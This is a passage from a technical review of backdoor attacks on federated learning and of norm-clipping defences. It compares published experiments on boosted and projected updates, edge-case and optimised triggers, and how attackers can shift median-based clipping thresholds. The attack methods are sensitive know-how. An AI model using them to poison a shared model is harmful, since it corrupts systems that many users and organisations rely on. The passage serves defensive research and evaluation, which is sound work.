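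The small differences in success rate under the tighter bound are weak evidence that direction doesn't matter, because all three attacks failed there and failed attacks have similar success rates however different their updates are. The results under the looser bounds show that the choice of method matters once the ball is large enough to contain a working backdoor, and that projected gradient descent is not always the best choice.

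The comparison does not include a distance penalty or plain rescaling, but a related experiment gives some idea of how much specialised training adds. Lycklama and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 times the median, raised the number of compromised clients per round, and compared the three attacks with ordinary training on mislabelled data. Anticipate gained the most over ordinary training, but ordinary training still reached at least 60% of Anticipate's backdoor accuracy. Under that threshold, the number of compromised clients mattered more than how they computed their updates.

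### Could a single round achieve more?

Sun and colleagues warned that boosted projection may not be the best single-round attack. They suggested that an attacker might directly craft the worst update within the norm limit, without boosting.

With or without the boost, the attacker can in principle produce any update the server accepts, because every update of norm at most M equals β times some difference of norm at most M/β. Boosted projection can still fall short because a few passes of training may miss the best model in the ball. The attacker also aims for the global model to land on w*, but the honest updates will shift it elsewhere. An attacker who could predict that shift would train for the model that results after averaging.

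Anticipate attempts such a prediction by simulating the honest clients, but under a well-chosen bound it did no better than the other two attacks. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and its parameters, and sees every honest update before sending its own. Using optimisation, scaling or interpolation, depending on the defence, this attacker broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. This supports the suspicion that standard attacks understate what is possible. However, an attacker outside the server would rarely see the other clients' updates, and secure aggregation hides them even from the server.

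After the main training stages, the attacker in *Bypassing Krum* pulls the update towards the reference update that Krum would be most likely to select, instead of projecting it onto a norm ball. The pull covers at most 75% of the distance, so at least a quarter of the malicious direction remains. The attacker then rescales the update to the median honest norm, subject to a minimum length that keeps the backdoor from vanishing. This minimum can make the update longer than the median, so the method does not guarantee that the update stays within a strict norm limit, as projection onto a ball does.

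An attacker can also look for a backdoor that needs a smaller change to the model. *FTA* (2023) replaces the fixed trigger with a flexible one and reports that the attack then needs a much smaller update norm. In its test, the server clipped every update to the average norm, computed after dropping the largest and smallest updates. On three image datasets, clipping weakened earlier attacks but had less effect on this one.

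## Does a fixed threshold hold against an attacker who knows it?

Attackers who knew the threshold have failed in some experiments and succeeded in others. Sun and colleagues stopped one with almost no loss of accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues controlled one client in 20 and planted a backdoor that worked on about 90% of targeted pictures. Both attackers kept their updates within the limit, so knowledge of the threshold cannot explain the difference. The experiments also differed in the share of malicious clients, the inputs the backdoor targeted, whether honest clients held correctly labelled examples of those inputs, and how far the threshold lay above the norms of honest clients' updates.

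### Misreading sevens as ones

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted by writer. Each of the 3,383 writers was one client with about 100 images, and the server drew 30 clients per round. Each client drawn trained a small image-recognition network for five passes over its own digits. The attacker picked a group of writers and tried to make the global model read their sevens, but not necessarily anyone else's, as ones.

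Unlike in earlier backdoor experiments, honest clients in this design could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens. Their updates could therefore train the model toward the right label in the same round that the attacker trained it toward the wrong one.

Sun and colleagues put one attacker in every round, who knew the threshold M and used boosted projection to stay within it. They tried thresholds of 3, 5 and 10, all of which would leave most honest updates unclipped, since 90% of those had norms below 2 in most rounds. They report that M = 3 mitigated the attack with almost no effect on the main task, but M = 5 was too loose to stop the attack on its own. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no final success rates, so it is unclear exactly how much of the backdoor survived at M = 3.

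The share of malicious users also mattered. With about 300 images of sevens from 30 writers as the target, Sun and colleagues compared an attacker who controlled 3.3% of users (about 112 of the 3,383 writers) with one who controlled 0.33% (about 11). They concluded that the backdoor weakens once the attacker controls less than 1% of users. They tested no share in between, so 1% is only a rough guide. They also ran this comparison only without a threshold and with M = 10, so it doesn't show whether M = 3 would hold against a larger group of attackers.

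At M = 10, the attacker targeted sevens from 10, 20, 30 and then 50 writers, and the backdoor became harder to plant as the number grew. The paper gives two reasons. The network has to fit more styles of handwriting without losing accuracy on the main task, and honest clients have more correctly labelled examples that can undo the backdoor. The attack is therefore easier when only a few particular inputs need to be misread.

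### How large is a threshold of 3?

Lycklama and colleagues tested a similar digit task and added the CIFAR-10 backdoor that labels green cars as birds. They call these targets prototypical because similar inputs occur often in the training data. One attacker took part in every round, among 30 clients for the digits and 40 for CIFAR-10. Without a threshold, the attacker kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Thresholds of 1.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy, even though the attacker knew them and used Anticipate, the attack that simulates future rounds.

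These numbers do not carry over from one paper to another, because the length of an honest update depends on the network, the learning rate, the number of local passes and the data. Both papers train on digits from 3,383 clients, yet their honest updates seem to differ considerably in length. Sun and colleagues give only the 90% figure of 2. Lycklama and colleagues report 1.5 times the median norm, which was 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. The median was therefore about 0.16 to 0.57 on the digits and 1.3 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10.

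The threshold of 1.0 that protected the digits was roughly 1.7 to 6 times the median there, and the 5.0 that protected CIFAR-10 was 2.7 to 3.8 times the median. The loose bounds of 10 and 30, under which attacks began to work, were at least 16 times the median. These ratios are approximate because the medians come from runs in which the threshold followed the median, and honest updates may have had somewhat different norms in the fixed-threshold runs. They are still consistent with the tests that set the threshold as a multiple of the median, where 1.5 times stopped the attacks and 15 times did not.

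Honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, but a fixed threshold does not shrink with them. Suppose the median update length on the digits falls from 0.57 to 0.16 during training. With a threshold of M = 1.0, the attacker can send an update about 1.75 times as long as a typical honest one at first, and about six times as long by the end. A server that picks M to suit the first rounds may therefore let through updates that are too large later. Lycklama and colleagues prefer a threshold that follows the median for this reason, but such a threshold is safe only if attackers cannot push the median up.

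### Several attackers in the same round

All the successful defences above were against one malicious client per round. Lycklama and colleagues also tested larger groups of attackers on the same common targets, dividing the boosted update among the compromised clients. For these runs they used a threshold of 1.5 times the median instead of a fixed number.

On the digits dataset, the attack's success rate was close to zero with up to two malicious clients among 30, but passed 50% with eight (26.7% of the clients in the round). On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed low with up to two malicious clients among 40 and passed 50% when half of the clients in the round were malicious.

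Adding up the lengths of the updates helps explain the digit result. Eight attackers who each send an update 1.5 times the median length, all in the same direction, can push the model by 12 median lengths. The 22 honest updates are each shorter, and they partly cancel because each client has different data. The attackers therefore no longer need to boost their updates. Even with the threshold lowered to the median, their updates could add up to eight median lengths.

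Lycklama and colleagues accept that norm limits cannot stop an attacker who permanently controls a large part of each round, but they consider such an attacker unlikely. In their threat model, fewer than 5% of a round's clients are malicious. If clients are selected at random from 3,383 users, an attacker would have to control about 900 of them to average eight per round. But in a consortium of 20 companies, a single dishonest member makes up 5% of every round.

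### One malicious client in 20

Fenaux and colleagues tested that share. They held back 2,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures for fine-tuning the finished model and divided the rest at random among 20 clients, 2,400 each. All 20 clients took part in every round. The results below are from before the fine-tuning. The backdoors used artificial triggers, either a pattern stamped onto the picture or one blended into it, and the model was meant to give any picture with the trigger the attacker's label. They counted an attack as successful when the model did so for more than half of these pictures, and they averaged their results over three runs.

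The attack on clipping is essentially train-and-scale, with the update scaled to length M, the clipping threshold. The attack uses no other information about the defense or the honest updates, so the result does not depend on the least realistic part of the paper's threat model, which lets the attacker see every honest update first.

With one malicious client, the stamped pattern reached a 90.49% success rate and main-task accuracy was 87.93%. The blended pattern reached 99.08%, with main-task accuracy of 88.08%. A second malicious client raised both success rates above 99.9%.

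Clipping did little to hinder these attacks. The stamped pattern had reached 99.62% without a defence, and clipping lowered that by nine percentage points. The blended pattern had reached only 87.60% without a defence and did better under clipping, perhaps because scaling to M lengthened updates that plain training would have left shorter. Main-task accuracy was also about five points higher with clipping. The threshold evidently still let honest clients learn, but the paper's text does not give its value or compare it with honest norms. A tighter threshold might have stopped a single attacker.

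Fenaux and colleagues varied the threshold in a test where eight of the 20 clients were malicious. The attack succeeded at every threshold they tried. Smaller thresholds delayed it and lowered main-task accuracy by up to 20%. They argue that only a very small threshold could stop an attacker who scales updates to the limit, and that the model would then lose much of its accuracy. The attack's success is unsurprising with 40% of clients malicious, since Lycklama and colleagues had already seen an attack on a common target succeed on the digits with 26.7% of clients malicious. The test is therefore weak evidence for the claim that every usable threshold fails against a single attacker.

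### What a tight threshold costs honest clients

The server cannot tell which updates are malicious, so a low enough threshold shortens honest updates too. Suppose the threshold is M and every honest update has norm h. As long as M is above h, an attacker who sends an update of norm M has M/h times the influence of an honest client. Once M falls below h, the server clips honest updates to norm M as well, so the attacker has the same influence as an honest client, and lowering the threshold further does not reduce it relative to theirs.

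If every honest update has length h = 0.5, a threshold of 3 lets the attacker send an update six times as long as an honest client's. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the two equal. Lowering it further to 0.1 cuts both to a fifth of that length, so the global model moves a fifth as far per round, but the attacker's influence relative to an honest client stays the same. Real honest updates vary in length, so the shift from limiting the attacker to slowing everyone is more gradual, and clients with long updates lose influence first.

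Whether one client with ordinary influence can plant a backdoor depends on the other clients' data. If many of them hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, their updates can outweigh the attacker's. If none of them do, nothing in their data directly opposes the backdoor, and a very low threshold may only delay it. In the test with eight attackers, low thresholds also delayed the backdoor without preventing it.

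Lycklama and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.1 for the digits and 1.0 for CIFAR-10 slowed the global model's training unnecessarily, because honest clients had to shrink their updates sharply. Both thresholds are below the median norms calculated above. The useful range of thresholds for a single attacker and a common target therefore begins near the length of a typical honest update and ends somewhere below 15 times that length.

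If training is slower, the server can run more rounds and may still reach an equally good final model. The extra rounds take time and communication, and they give the attacker more opportunities to contribute.

*FedDefender* (2023) reports that norm clipping gave no protection against the backdoor and reduced the global model's accuracy in tests with 20 and with 30 clients. A threshold below the norms of honest updates could produce both effects, as in the example with M = 0.1, although a small number of clients and a strong backdoor could also contribute. However, in a separate test of *FedDefender*'s false alarm rate, with 20 clients and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, clipping and plain averaging gave about the same accuracy.

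### Tests under a shared protocol

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that runs 14 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions to make their results comparable. By default, the attacker controls 10% of clients, the server selects clients at random, and the attack runs for 300 rounds after the model has converged. Malicious clients can share information and train however they like, but they do not know how the server combines updates. This is a reasonable model of many attackers, but it is less suited to judging a threshold that the attacker knows, which is the harder case for the defender.

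The benchmark also sets the server's learning rate η to 0.1 for the defences that use one. One client can move the model by at most ηM/n, so with the same threshold M, an attacker can move it only a tenth as far as it could with η = 1. Comparisons of thresholds from different papers therefore also need to account for η.

Dao and colleagues list other differences that make published results hard to compare, including how often the attacker takes part and whether the server weights clients by dataset size. Researchers often don't say whether malicious clients share one poisoned dataset or each have their own, though Dao and colleagues found that this greatly affects how well an attack works and how long it lasts. They also found mistakes in the code of published attacks. For example, most implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, but a real attacker would have to add it to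 the original image.

In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested clipping combined with slight Gaussian noise under one protocol. They mainly studied whether attackers gain from splitting a trigger among several clients, but they also included attackers who all used the complete trigger. These attackers controlled four of 100 clients, and the server drew ten clients at random for each of 200 rounds. On average, that gives 80 malicious updates, with no attacker in about 65% of the rounds. The attackers did not boost their updates or adapt them to the clipping threshold.

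Even so, the complete trigger reached a success rate of 71.46% on CIFAR-10 and 66.18% on Fashion-MNIST by the end of the attack. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, it reached only 0.41%. The attackers used the same trigger, share of poisoned examples and amount of local training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both experiments used a two-layer convolutional network. A defence that appears to work well on handwritten digits can therefore fail on other greyscale images of similar size. The CIFAR-10 result is less comparable because the attackers there poisoned fewer examples per batch but trained for six passes instead of two.

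Lian and colleagues compared clipping plus noise with three defences that inspect individual updates. On Fashion-MNIST, all three kept the backdoor's success rate below 3%. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reduced it to 9.39%, FLAME to 27.66%, and FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes on its own clean data, to 20.56%. Clipping plus noise was the weakest of the four defences on both datasets, but it had the highest main-task accuracy, at 89.02% on Fashion-MNIST and 86.61% on CIFAR-10, though FLTrust came within 0.2 points of it on CIFAR-10.

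### Comparing the settings

The table lists the settings that seem most likely to explain the different outcomes. For the fixed thresholds of Lycklama and colleagues, it gives the approximate multiples of the median derived above.

| Experiment | Malicious clients | Target | Correct examples held by honest clients | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30, every round | Sevens from chosen writers | Allowed | 3, with 90% of honest norms below 2 | Attack mitigated |
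| Sun and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30, every round | Sevens from chosen writers | Allowed | 5 | Attack not stopped |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30, every round | Sevens | Common | 1.0, about 1.7 to 6 times the median | Attack stopped |
| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 40, every round | Green cars | Common | 5.0, about 2.7 to 3.8 times the median | Attack stopped |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 8 of 30, every round | Sevens | Common | 1.5 times the median | Success above 50% |
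| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 40, every round | Green cars | Common | 1.5 times the median | Success above 50% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 20, every round | Any picture with the trigger | None with the trigger | Value not stated in the text | 90.49% or 99.08%, depending on the trigger |
| Lian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 of 100, 10 drawn per round | Any picture with the trigger | None with the trigger | Clipping plus slight noise | 71.46% |

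Comparisons within a paper are the most reliable because fewer things change at once. Sun and colleagues changed only the threshold, and the attack failed at 3 but worked at 5. Lycklama and colleagues kept the threshold at 1.5 times the median and raised the number of attackers until the defence failed. So for a common target, both the threshold and the number of attackers can determine whether the attack works.

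Neither of these explains the gap between the papers very well. Attackers made up 5% of the round in two CIFAR-10 experiments, but two attackers among 40 had little success with green cars, while one among 20 reached a 90.49% success rate with a stamped trigger. Lian and colleagues used a smaller average share of attackers, who ignored the threshold, yet their trigger also worked on most pictures.

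The kind of target is the most plausible explanation, because honest clients see plenty of ordinary cars but no pictures with the attacker's trigger. But Fenaux and colleagues also gave every client a random sample of the same data, whereas Lycklama and colleagues divided the data unevenly. The threshold Fenaux and colleagues used may also have been much looser relative to the norms of honest updates. An experiment that isolates the effect of the target would have to change the target while keeping the threshold, the data and the number of attackers the same.

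## Why do rare inputs and artificial triggers need so little norm?

In a similar experiment, Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoors on common inputs with backdoors on inputs that honest clients almost never hold, using the same two training tasks and the same rule for setting the threshold. The bound stopped the backdoors on common inputs, but an attacker who took part in every round could still plant those on rare inputs. The rare inputs came from Wang and colleagues, who call such attacks edge-case backdoors.

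### How to build an edge-case backdoor

Wang and colleagues define an edge-case set as a set of labelled examples whose inputs each have probability at most p, for some small p above zero. The attacker can give these inputs any labels. The definition leaves out inputs with probability zero because a server can detect those more easily.

CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but no Southwest Airlines planes. The attacker's Southwest images come from 245 downloaded photographs, which were shrunk to the dataset's 32 by 32 pixels and split into 196 for training and 49 for testing. Adding rotated copies raised these totals to 784 and 196. The attacker labels them all as trucks. For the digit task, the attacker labels 660 sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. Most of these sevens have a horizontal bar, unlike the sevens in the honest clients' data. A third backdoor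 labels tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

An attacker can also estimate how rare an input is. The attacker runs ordinary examples through a trained network, records the values in its second-to-last layer, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, with one Gaussian per class. The fitted mixture gives a probability density for any new input. The Swedish digits had a much lower density than ordinary test digits.

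The attacker trains on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. The attack was weak when the mixture had too few rare examples, and on CIFAR-10 it was also weak when the attacker trained on rare examples alone. Wang and colleagues report that their attacks work well when rare examples make up more than half of the mixture. But their digit mixture had 66 rare examples and 100 ordinary ones, so half is not a strict minimum.

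### How far the weights have to move

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained network misclassify them. Suppose that altering each of k inputs by at most ε would make the network give the attacker's labels. The theorem says that the attacker can leave those inputs unaltered and get the same labels by changing the weights of a single layer, by at most

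ε√k / ρ

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs for every ordinary and backdoor example. It is small when the inputs for one example are nearly a linear combination of the inputs for others. With ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the limit is 2 when ρ = 0.5 and 20 when ρ = 0.05. The theorem uses a different matrix norm, but its proof also gives the same limit for Euclidean length, which clipping restricts.

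In the proof, the attacker looks for new weights for the layer that meet two conditions. On ordinary examples, the layer's output must not change. On each backdoor example, the layer must produce the output that the adversarial version would have produced under the old weights. The later layers don't change, so they turn that output into the attacker's label. Both conditions are linear equations in the weight change, and the solution with the smallest norm stays within the limit.

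The same equations give a minimum for this construction. The weight change must be at least

(change needed in the layer's output) / (distance to the nearest ordinary example)

with the distance measured between the values that the layer receives. Consider a neuron with two inputs. An ordinary example reaches it as (1, 0), and its output there must stay the same, so the attacker cannot touch the first weight. On the backdoor example, the output has to rise by 1. If that example reaches the neuron as (0, 1), adding 1 to the second weight is enough. If it arrives as (1, 0.1), almost the same as the ordinary example, the attacker has to add 10. Rare inputs therefore need less norm if the network represents them differently from ordinary ones.

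The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real networks. It covers fully connected networks in which no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1. It also requires the values the layer receives for different examples to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more examples than inputs to the layer. The final layer of the CIFAR-10 network in these experiments has 512 inputs, but the dataset has 50,000 training pictures. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and an attacker's training may not find them. The theorem helps explain why rare inputs are easier targets, but a server can't use it to choose M.

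### Edge-case backdoors under clipping

Clipping at norm 2 did not keep the Southwest backdoor out of the CIFAR-10 model, whether the attacker projected the updates or only poisoned the data. The tweet backdoor also got past a threshold of 1.5 with both methods. Wang and colleagues show the success rates only as curves, and they do not compare the thresholds with the norms of honest updates in the text.

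The radius used for the tweets better shows how little norm a rare backdoor can need. With model replacement, the attacker kept the trained model within 0.01 of the global model before boosting the update. Each round had ten clients, so with equal weights the boosted update would have a norm of at most 0.1, a fifteenth of the threshold.

### Rare and common inputs under the same bound

Lycklama and colleagues compared rare inputs (the same Southwest planes and Swedish sevens) with common ones (the green cars and ordinary sevens from their other tests). The clipping threshold was 1.5 times the median norm. With an attacker in every round, the success rate on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. On common inputs it stayed below 10% throughout training. A single-round attack failed on both kinds of input, so the attacker had to participate repeatedly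 even for the rare ones.

The targets differed in the amount of training data as well as in rarity. The attacker had 784 training pictures of Southwest planes but only 30 of green cars, and a larger set may make a backdoor easier to learn. Lycklama and colleagues therefore also ran a closer comparison by adding an artificial pixel pattern to the same common pictures. Under the same bound, the pattern raised backdoor accuracy by "more than 85%" on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10.

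The paper doesn't specify whether these increases are in percentage points, but they probably are. A relative rise of 85% from a base below 10% would leave the success rate under 19%, and the paper describes the modified attack as successful. On CIFAR-10, a gain of about 25 points would still leave the success rate below 35%.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, one attacker among 20 reached 90.49% with a stamped trigger, while attackers targeting green cars mostly failed. This result suggests that the trigger probably explains part of the difference, but a gain of about 25 points would not explain all of it. A looser threshold or the more even division of data may also have helped the lone attacker.

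### Why honest training leaves the backdoor in place

If an honest client holds ordinary sevens and the global model starts classifying them as ones, the client's loss rises and its update pushes the model back. With the standard classification loss, the push on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If the attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, the push becomes nine times as strong. If the backdoor instead targets sevens written with a bar, a client that has none of them has no such loss to reduce. Its updates may still damage the backdoor as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for many inputs.

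Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share in all five tasks, which included large photographs and word prediction, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples. Honest clients therefore need to hold a large share of the rare examples to protect the model.

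Backdoors also need little norm because large networks have room to learn rare cases alongside the main task. Widening the CIFAR-10 network made the backdoor easier to plant, and narrowing it made it harder. The tweet classifier learned the backdoor easily when its word representations had 100 or more dimensions and less easily with fewer. The drawback of shrinking the model as a defence is that smaller networks also did worse on the main task.

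Lycklama and colleagues connect this to Vitaly Feldman's theory that networks must memorise rare examples to perform well, because real datasets contain many small, unusual groups. A server that prevented this memorisation would also prevent honest clients from teaching the model about their unusual data.

If these attacks succeed mainly through memorisation, an attacker should gain little by crafting the update instead of just mislabelling data. The evidence for this is mixed. On random-noise images, data poisoning was about as accurate as crafted updates. On the rare natural inputs, Lycklama and colleagues call data poisoning "similarly effective", but they define this as "within 50%" of the crafted attack's accuracy, which could mean a success rate only half as high.

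The noise images are an extreme case because no honest client holds anything like them. Even under the norm bound, the model learned them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds, while the Southwest planes took 500 rounds to reach 50% accuracy. This fits the idea that honest updates counteract a backdoor only where honest data resembles the backdoor's inputs. Southwest planes look much like other planes, which honest clients label correctly.

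The noise result is weaker evidence that the network memorises individual pictures, because it could have learned to give the attacker's label to anything noisy. The Southwest test measured success on pictures outside the attacker's training set, so the network must have learned something general about those planes. It seems to have memorised a small group of inputs there rather than individual images.

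### Triggers fitted to the model

In the formula for the smallest weight change, a rare input reduces the change needed because it is farther from ordinary examples. An attacker who chooses the trigger can also reduce the change needed in the layer's output, by finding one that already pushes the network towards the chosen label. In the two-input example, if the trigger supplies 0.8 of the required rise of 1, the weight only has to supply 0.2.

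*FTA* uses a second network to generate a different, faint trigger for each picture. The attacker first trains this generator, with the classifier fixed, until the altered pictures get the target label. The attacker then fixes the generator and trains the classifier on clean and altered pictures. When this second step begins, the classifier already represents the altered pictures much like real members of the target class, so it can reuse most of what it does for that class. The attacker repeats both steps whenever selected, because the global model keeps changing.

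Under clipping, *FTA* outperformed earlier attacks on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, handwritten characters, its success rate exceeded 98%, but earlier attacks ended at a similar level. Honest updates on that task had a norm of about 1.2 in round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The server set its clipping bound from the average norm, so the bound was looser for handwritten characters.

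*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two fixed clipping thresholds. The attacker makes several copies of the global model and trains each on different local data at a different learning rate, to imitate the variety among honest clients. The attacker then adjusts one trigger until it works on all the copies, taking larger steps when the copies agree on how to change it. Finally, the attacker trains on pictures with the trigger and sends the update, without knowing the threshold.

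On CIFAR-10, the server drew ten of 100 clients in each of 50 rounds, so a single malicious client would take part five times on average. The table compares the attack with A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, and with Neurotoxin, which uses a fixed pattern.

| Attack | Malicious clients of 100 | No defence | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.76% | 0.52% | 0.43% |
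| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.36% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

If the ten clients had equal weight, an update clipped to norm 0.1 could move the global model by at most 0.01. Five such updates could move it by at most 0.05 in total, after which the backdoor worked on about nine in ten pictures. A threshold of 1.0 made no difference to either attack with an optimised trigger, but it reduced the success rate of ten Neurotoxin clients from 63.50% to 3.35%. So an artificial trigger alone is not always enough when the attacker has so few rounds.

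However, some of this success did not depend on the updates. Qin and colleagues tried an optimised trigger on a network that had never received a poisoned update, and it worked on 50.38% of pictures. Such a trigger is partly an adversarial pattern, and limiting updates cannot remove that part. A fair measure of a defence would subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the updates seem to have mattered more. The attack's success rate was 0.88% under Krum but 90.45% under clipping. All of these experiments used one random seed, so small differences between them mean little. The attacker also needs to add the trigger to inputs when the model is in use because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, it is unlikely to appear in real inputs otherwise.

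### Does the attacker have to keep taking part?

Lycklama and colleagues accept that a norm bound cannot stop a persistent attacker who targets rare inputs. They argue that such attackers are unlikely in large deployments because the server picks clients at random. An attacker has a good chance of being picked once, but the bound stops single-round attacks. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of clients to take part regularly, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment.

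The optimised triggers shorten the attack but don't necessarily reduce the share of clients it needs. In the experiment with 100 clients, the server filled 500 places over 50 rounds, and the attacker expected to get five, or 1%. If the server drew the same number of clients from a million, an attacker would need to control about 10,000 clients to expect five places. The argument of Lycklama and colleagues therefore still applies to these newer attacks on phone networks.

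Wang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can succeed when attackers control less than 1% of clients. They tested a share of 0.5%, which on CIFAR-10 means one client out of 200, and the server would pick that client about once every 20 rounds. The backdoor took longer to plant, but the attack still succeeded when training ran long enough. They do not mention a norm limit in this test, so it does not establish how small a share would be enough under a tight bound.

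The argument fails for a small consortium whose members all take part in every round. With 30 members and conditions like those in the digit experiment, one dishonest member acting alone could reach a 50% success rate on rare inputs in about 75 rounds.

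## Can attackers move a threshold set from the median norm?

Backdoors on rare inputs succeeded against the threshold that Lycklama and colleagues used, even though the attacker only stayed within it without trying to raise it. The server calculated that threshold from the norms of the clients' updates, so an attacker could also try to raise it. A minority of clients can move a median only a limited distance, which depends on how much honest clients' norms differ. That limit disappears in any round where attackers happen to be the majority.

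### Why servers let the threshold follow the clients

Honest updates get shorter during training, so a fixed threshold becomes looser relative to them. *FLAME* shows that their average norm falls on all three of its datasets.

A server could lower the threshold on a schedule instead. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) say a schedule is even harder to choose than a single value, because update norms depend on the network, the loss, the amount of data on each device and the clients' learning rate. Typical norms ranged from 0.22 to 135 across their six tasks. Their aim was to choose a good threshold for privacy, not to stop backdoors. A low threshold discards information from the updates, while a high one requires more privacy noise.

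### Four thresholds based on the median

In *FLAME*, the server measures the norms of all n updates in the current round and clips at their median:

M_t = median(‖u_1‖, …, ‖u_n‖)

Lycklama and colleagues multiply the median by a small number r, usually 1.5. They warn that clipping at the median itself would affect half the updates and slow training drastically.

Andrew and colleagues found that clipping at the median did about as well as the best fixed threshold on five of six tasks. The exception was a task built from Stack Overflow posts, where it scored 51.5 against 56.1. However, they retuned the server's learning rate η for the clipped runs, trying values up to ten times the original. A higher η compensates for shorter updates, but it also raises ηM/n, the farthest one client can move the model, and so removes some of the protection that clipping provides.

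*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) proposes ClippedClustering, a defence that stores the norm of every update since training began and clips updates at the median of those norms. It then groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group.

A median taken over a long history of norms reacts slowly when the norms change. Suppose honest norms fall steadily from 0.57 to 0.16 over training and differ little between clients. At the end, the median of the history is about 0.37, or 2.3 times the length of a current honest update. ClippedClustering's threshold therefore becomes looser relative to honest updates as training goes on, though less so than a threshold fixed at the start.

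A fourth variant, from *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), uses the median norm of one round as the threshold for the next. Clients, including attackers, therefore know the threshold before they train.

### Tracking the median with one bit per client

Andrew and colleagues avoid collecting norms at all. The server sends out its current threshold C, and each client answers with one bit, 1 if its update has norm at most C and 0 if it is longer. The server calculates the share of ones, b, and adjusts the threshold:

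C ← C · exp(−η_C (b − γ))

Here γ is the target quantile, 0.5 for the median, and η_C is the step size, which they set to 0.2. If 70% of updates fit under the threshold, b − γ is 0.2, and the threshold falls by about 4%. If none fit, it rises by about 10.5%. On average, it stops moving when half fit.

The rule comes from a loss function whose minimum lies at the desired quantile. For a norm X and a threshold C, the loss is (1 − γ)(C − X) if X is at most C and γ(X − C) otherwise. Its slope with respect to C is 1 − γ in the first case and −γ in the second. The average slope is therefore the share of norms at or below C, minus γ, which is zero when C is the γ quantile. The server lowers C when this slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. The exponential makes each step proportional to the current threshold, so the threshold stays positive and can quickly correct a starting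 value that is far too small. From 0.1, the paper's usual starting value, the threshold takes about 23 rounds to grow tenfold if every update's norm exceeds it.

The server also adds noise to the count of ones for privacy. With the recommended setting, the error in b is below 0.1 in about 95% of rounds, which changes the threshold by at most 2%. This noise averages out over many rounds, whereas false bits from the same attackers keep moving the threshold in the same direction.

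*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes using this method with a target of 0.5. The method reduced tuning on many tasks, but a German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. For a British English model, the estimate settled, and the developers could then fix the threshold at 5. Attackers cannot move a fixed threshold, but it also no longer adjusts to the norms of honest updates.

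Clipping at a quantile always affects some honest updates, whether the server tracks the quantile or calculates it directly. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves an error that does not vanish, and shows that changing the quantile during training can control this error.

### How far a minority can push

Let ρ be the share of malicious norms in a round and F(m) the share of honest norms at or below m. If every attacker reports a norm longer than any honest one, only honest clients can have norms at or below the median. These make up (1 − ρ)F(m) of all clients, and at the median this must equal one half:

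(1 − ρ)F(m) = 0.5, so F(m) = 0.5/(1 − ρ)

If every attacker reports a norm shorter than any honest one, all the malicious norms lie below the median:

ρ + (1 − ρ)F(m) = 0.5, so F(m) = (0.5 − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the median is at the 62.5th percentile of honest norms in the first case and at the 37.5th in the second. The table gives the percentiles for other values of ρ.

| Malicious share ρ | Percentile if attackers report very long norms | Percentile if attackers report very short norms |
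|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| 45% | 90.9 | 9.1 |

The median depends only on how many norms lie on each side of it, so an attacker who reports a norm of 1,000,000 raises it no further than one who reports a norm slightly above the largest honest one. For example, eight honest clients with norms 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 have a median of 0.44 and an average of 0.49. If two attackers join and report norms of 100, the median rises to 0.48, while the average rises to 20.4.

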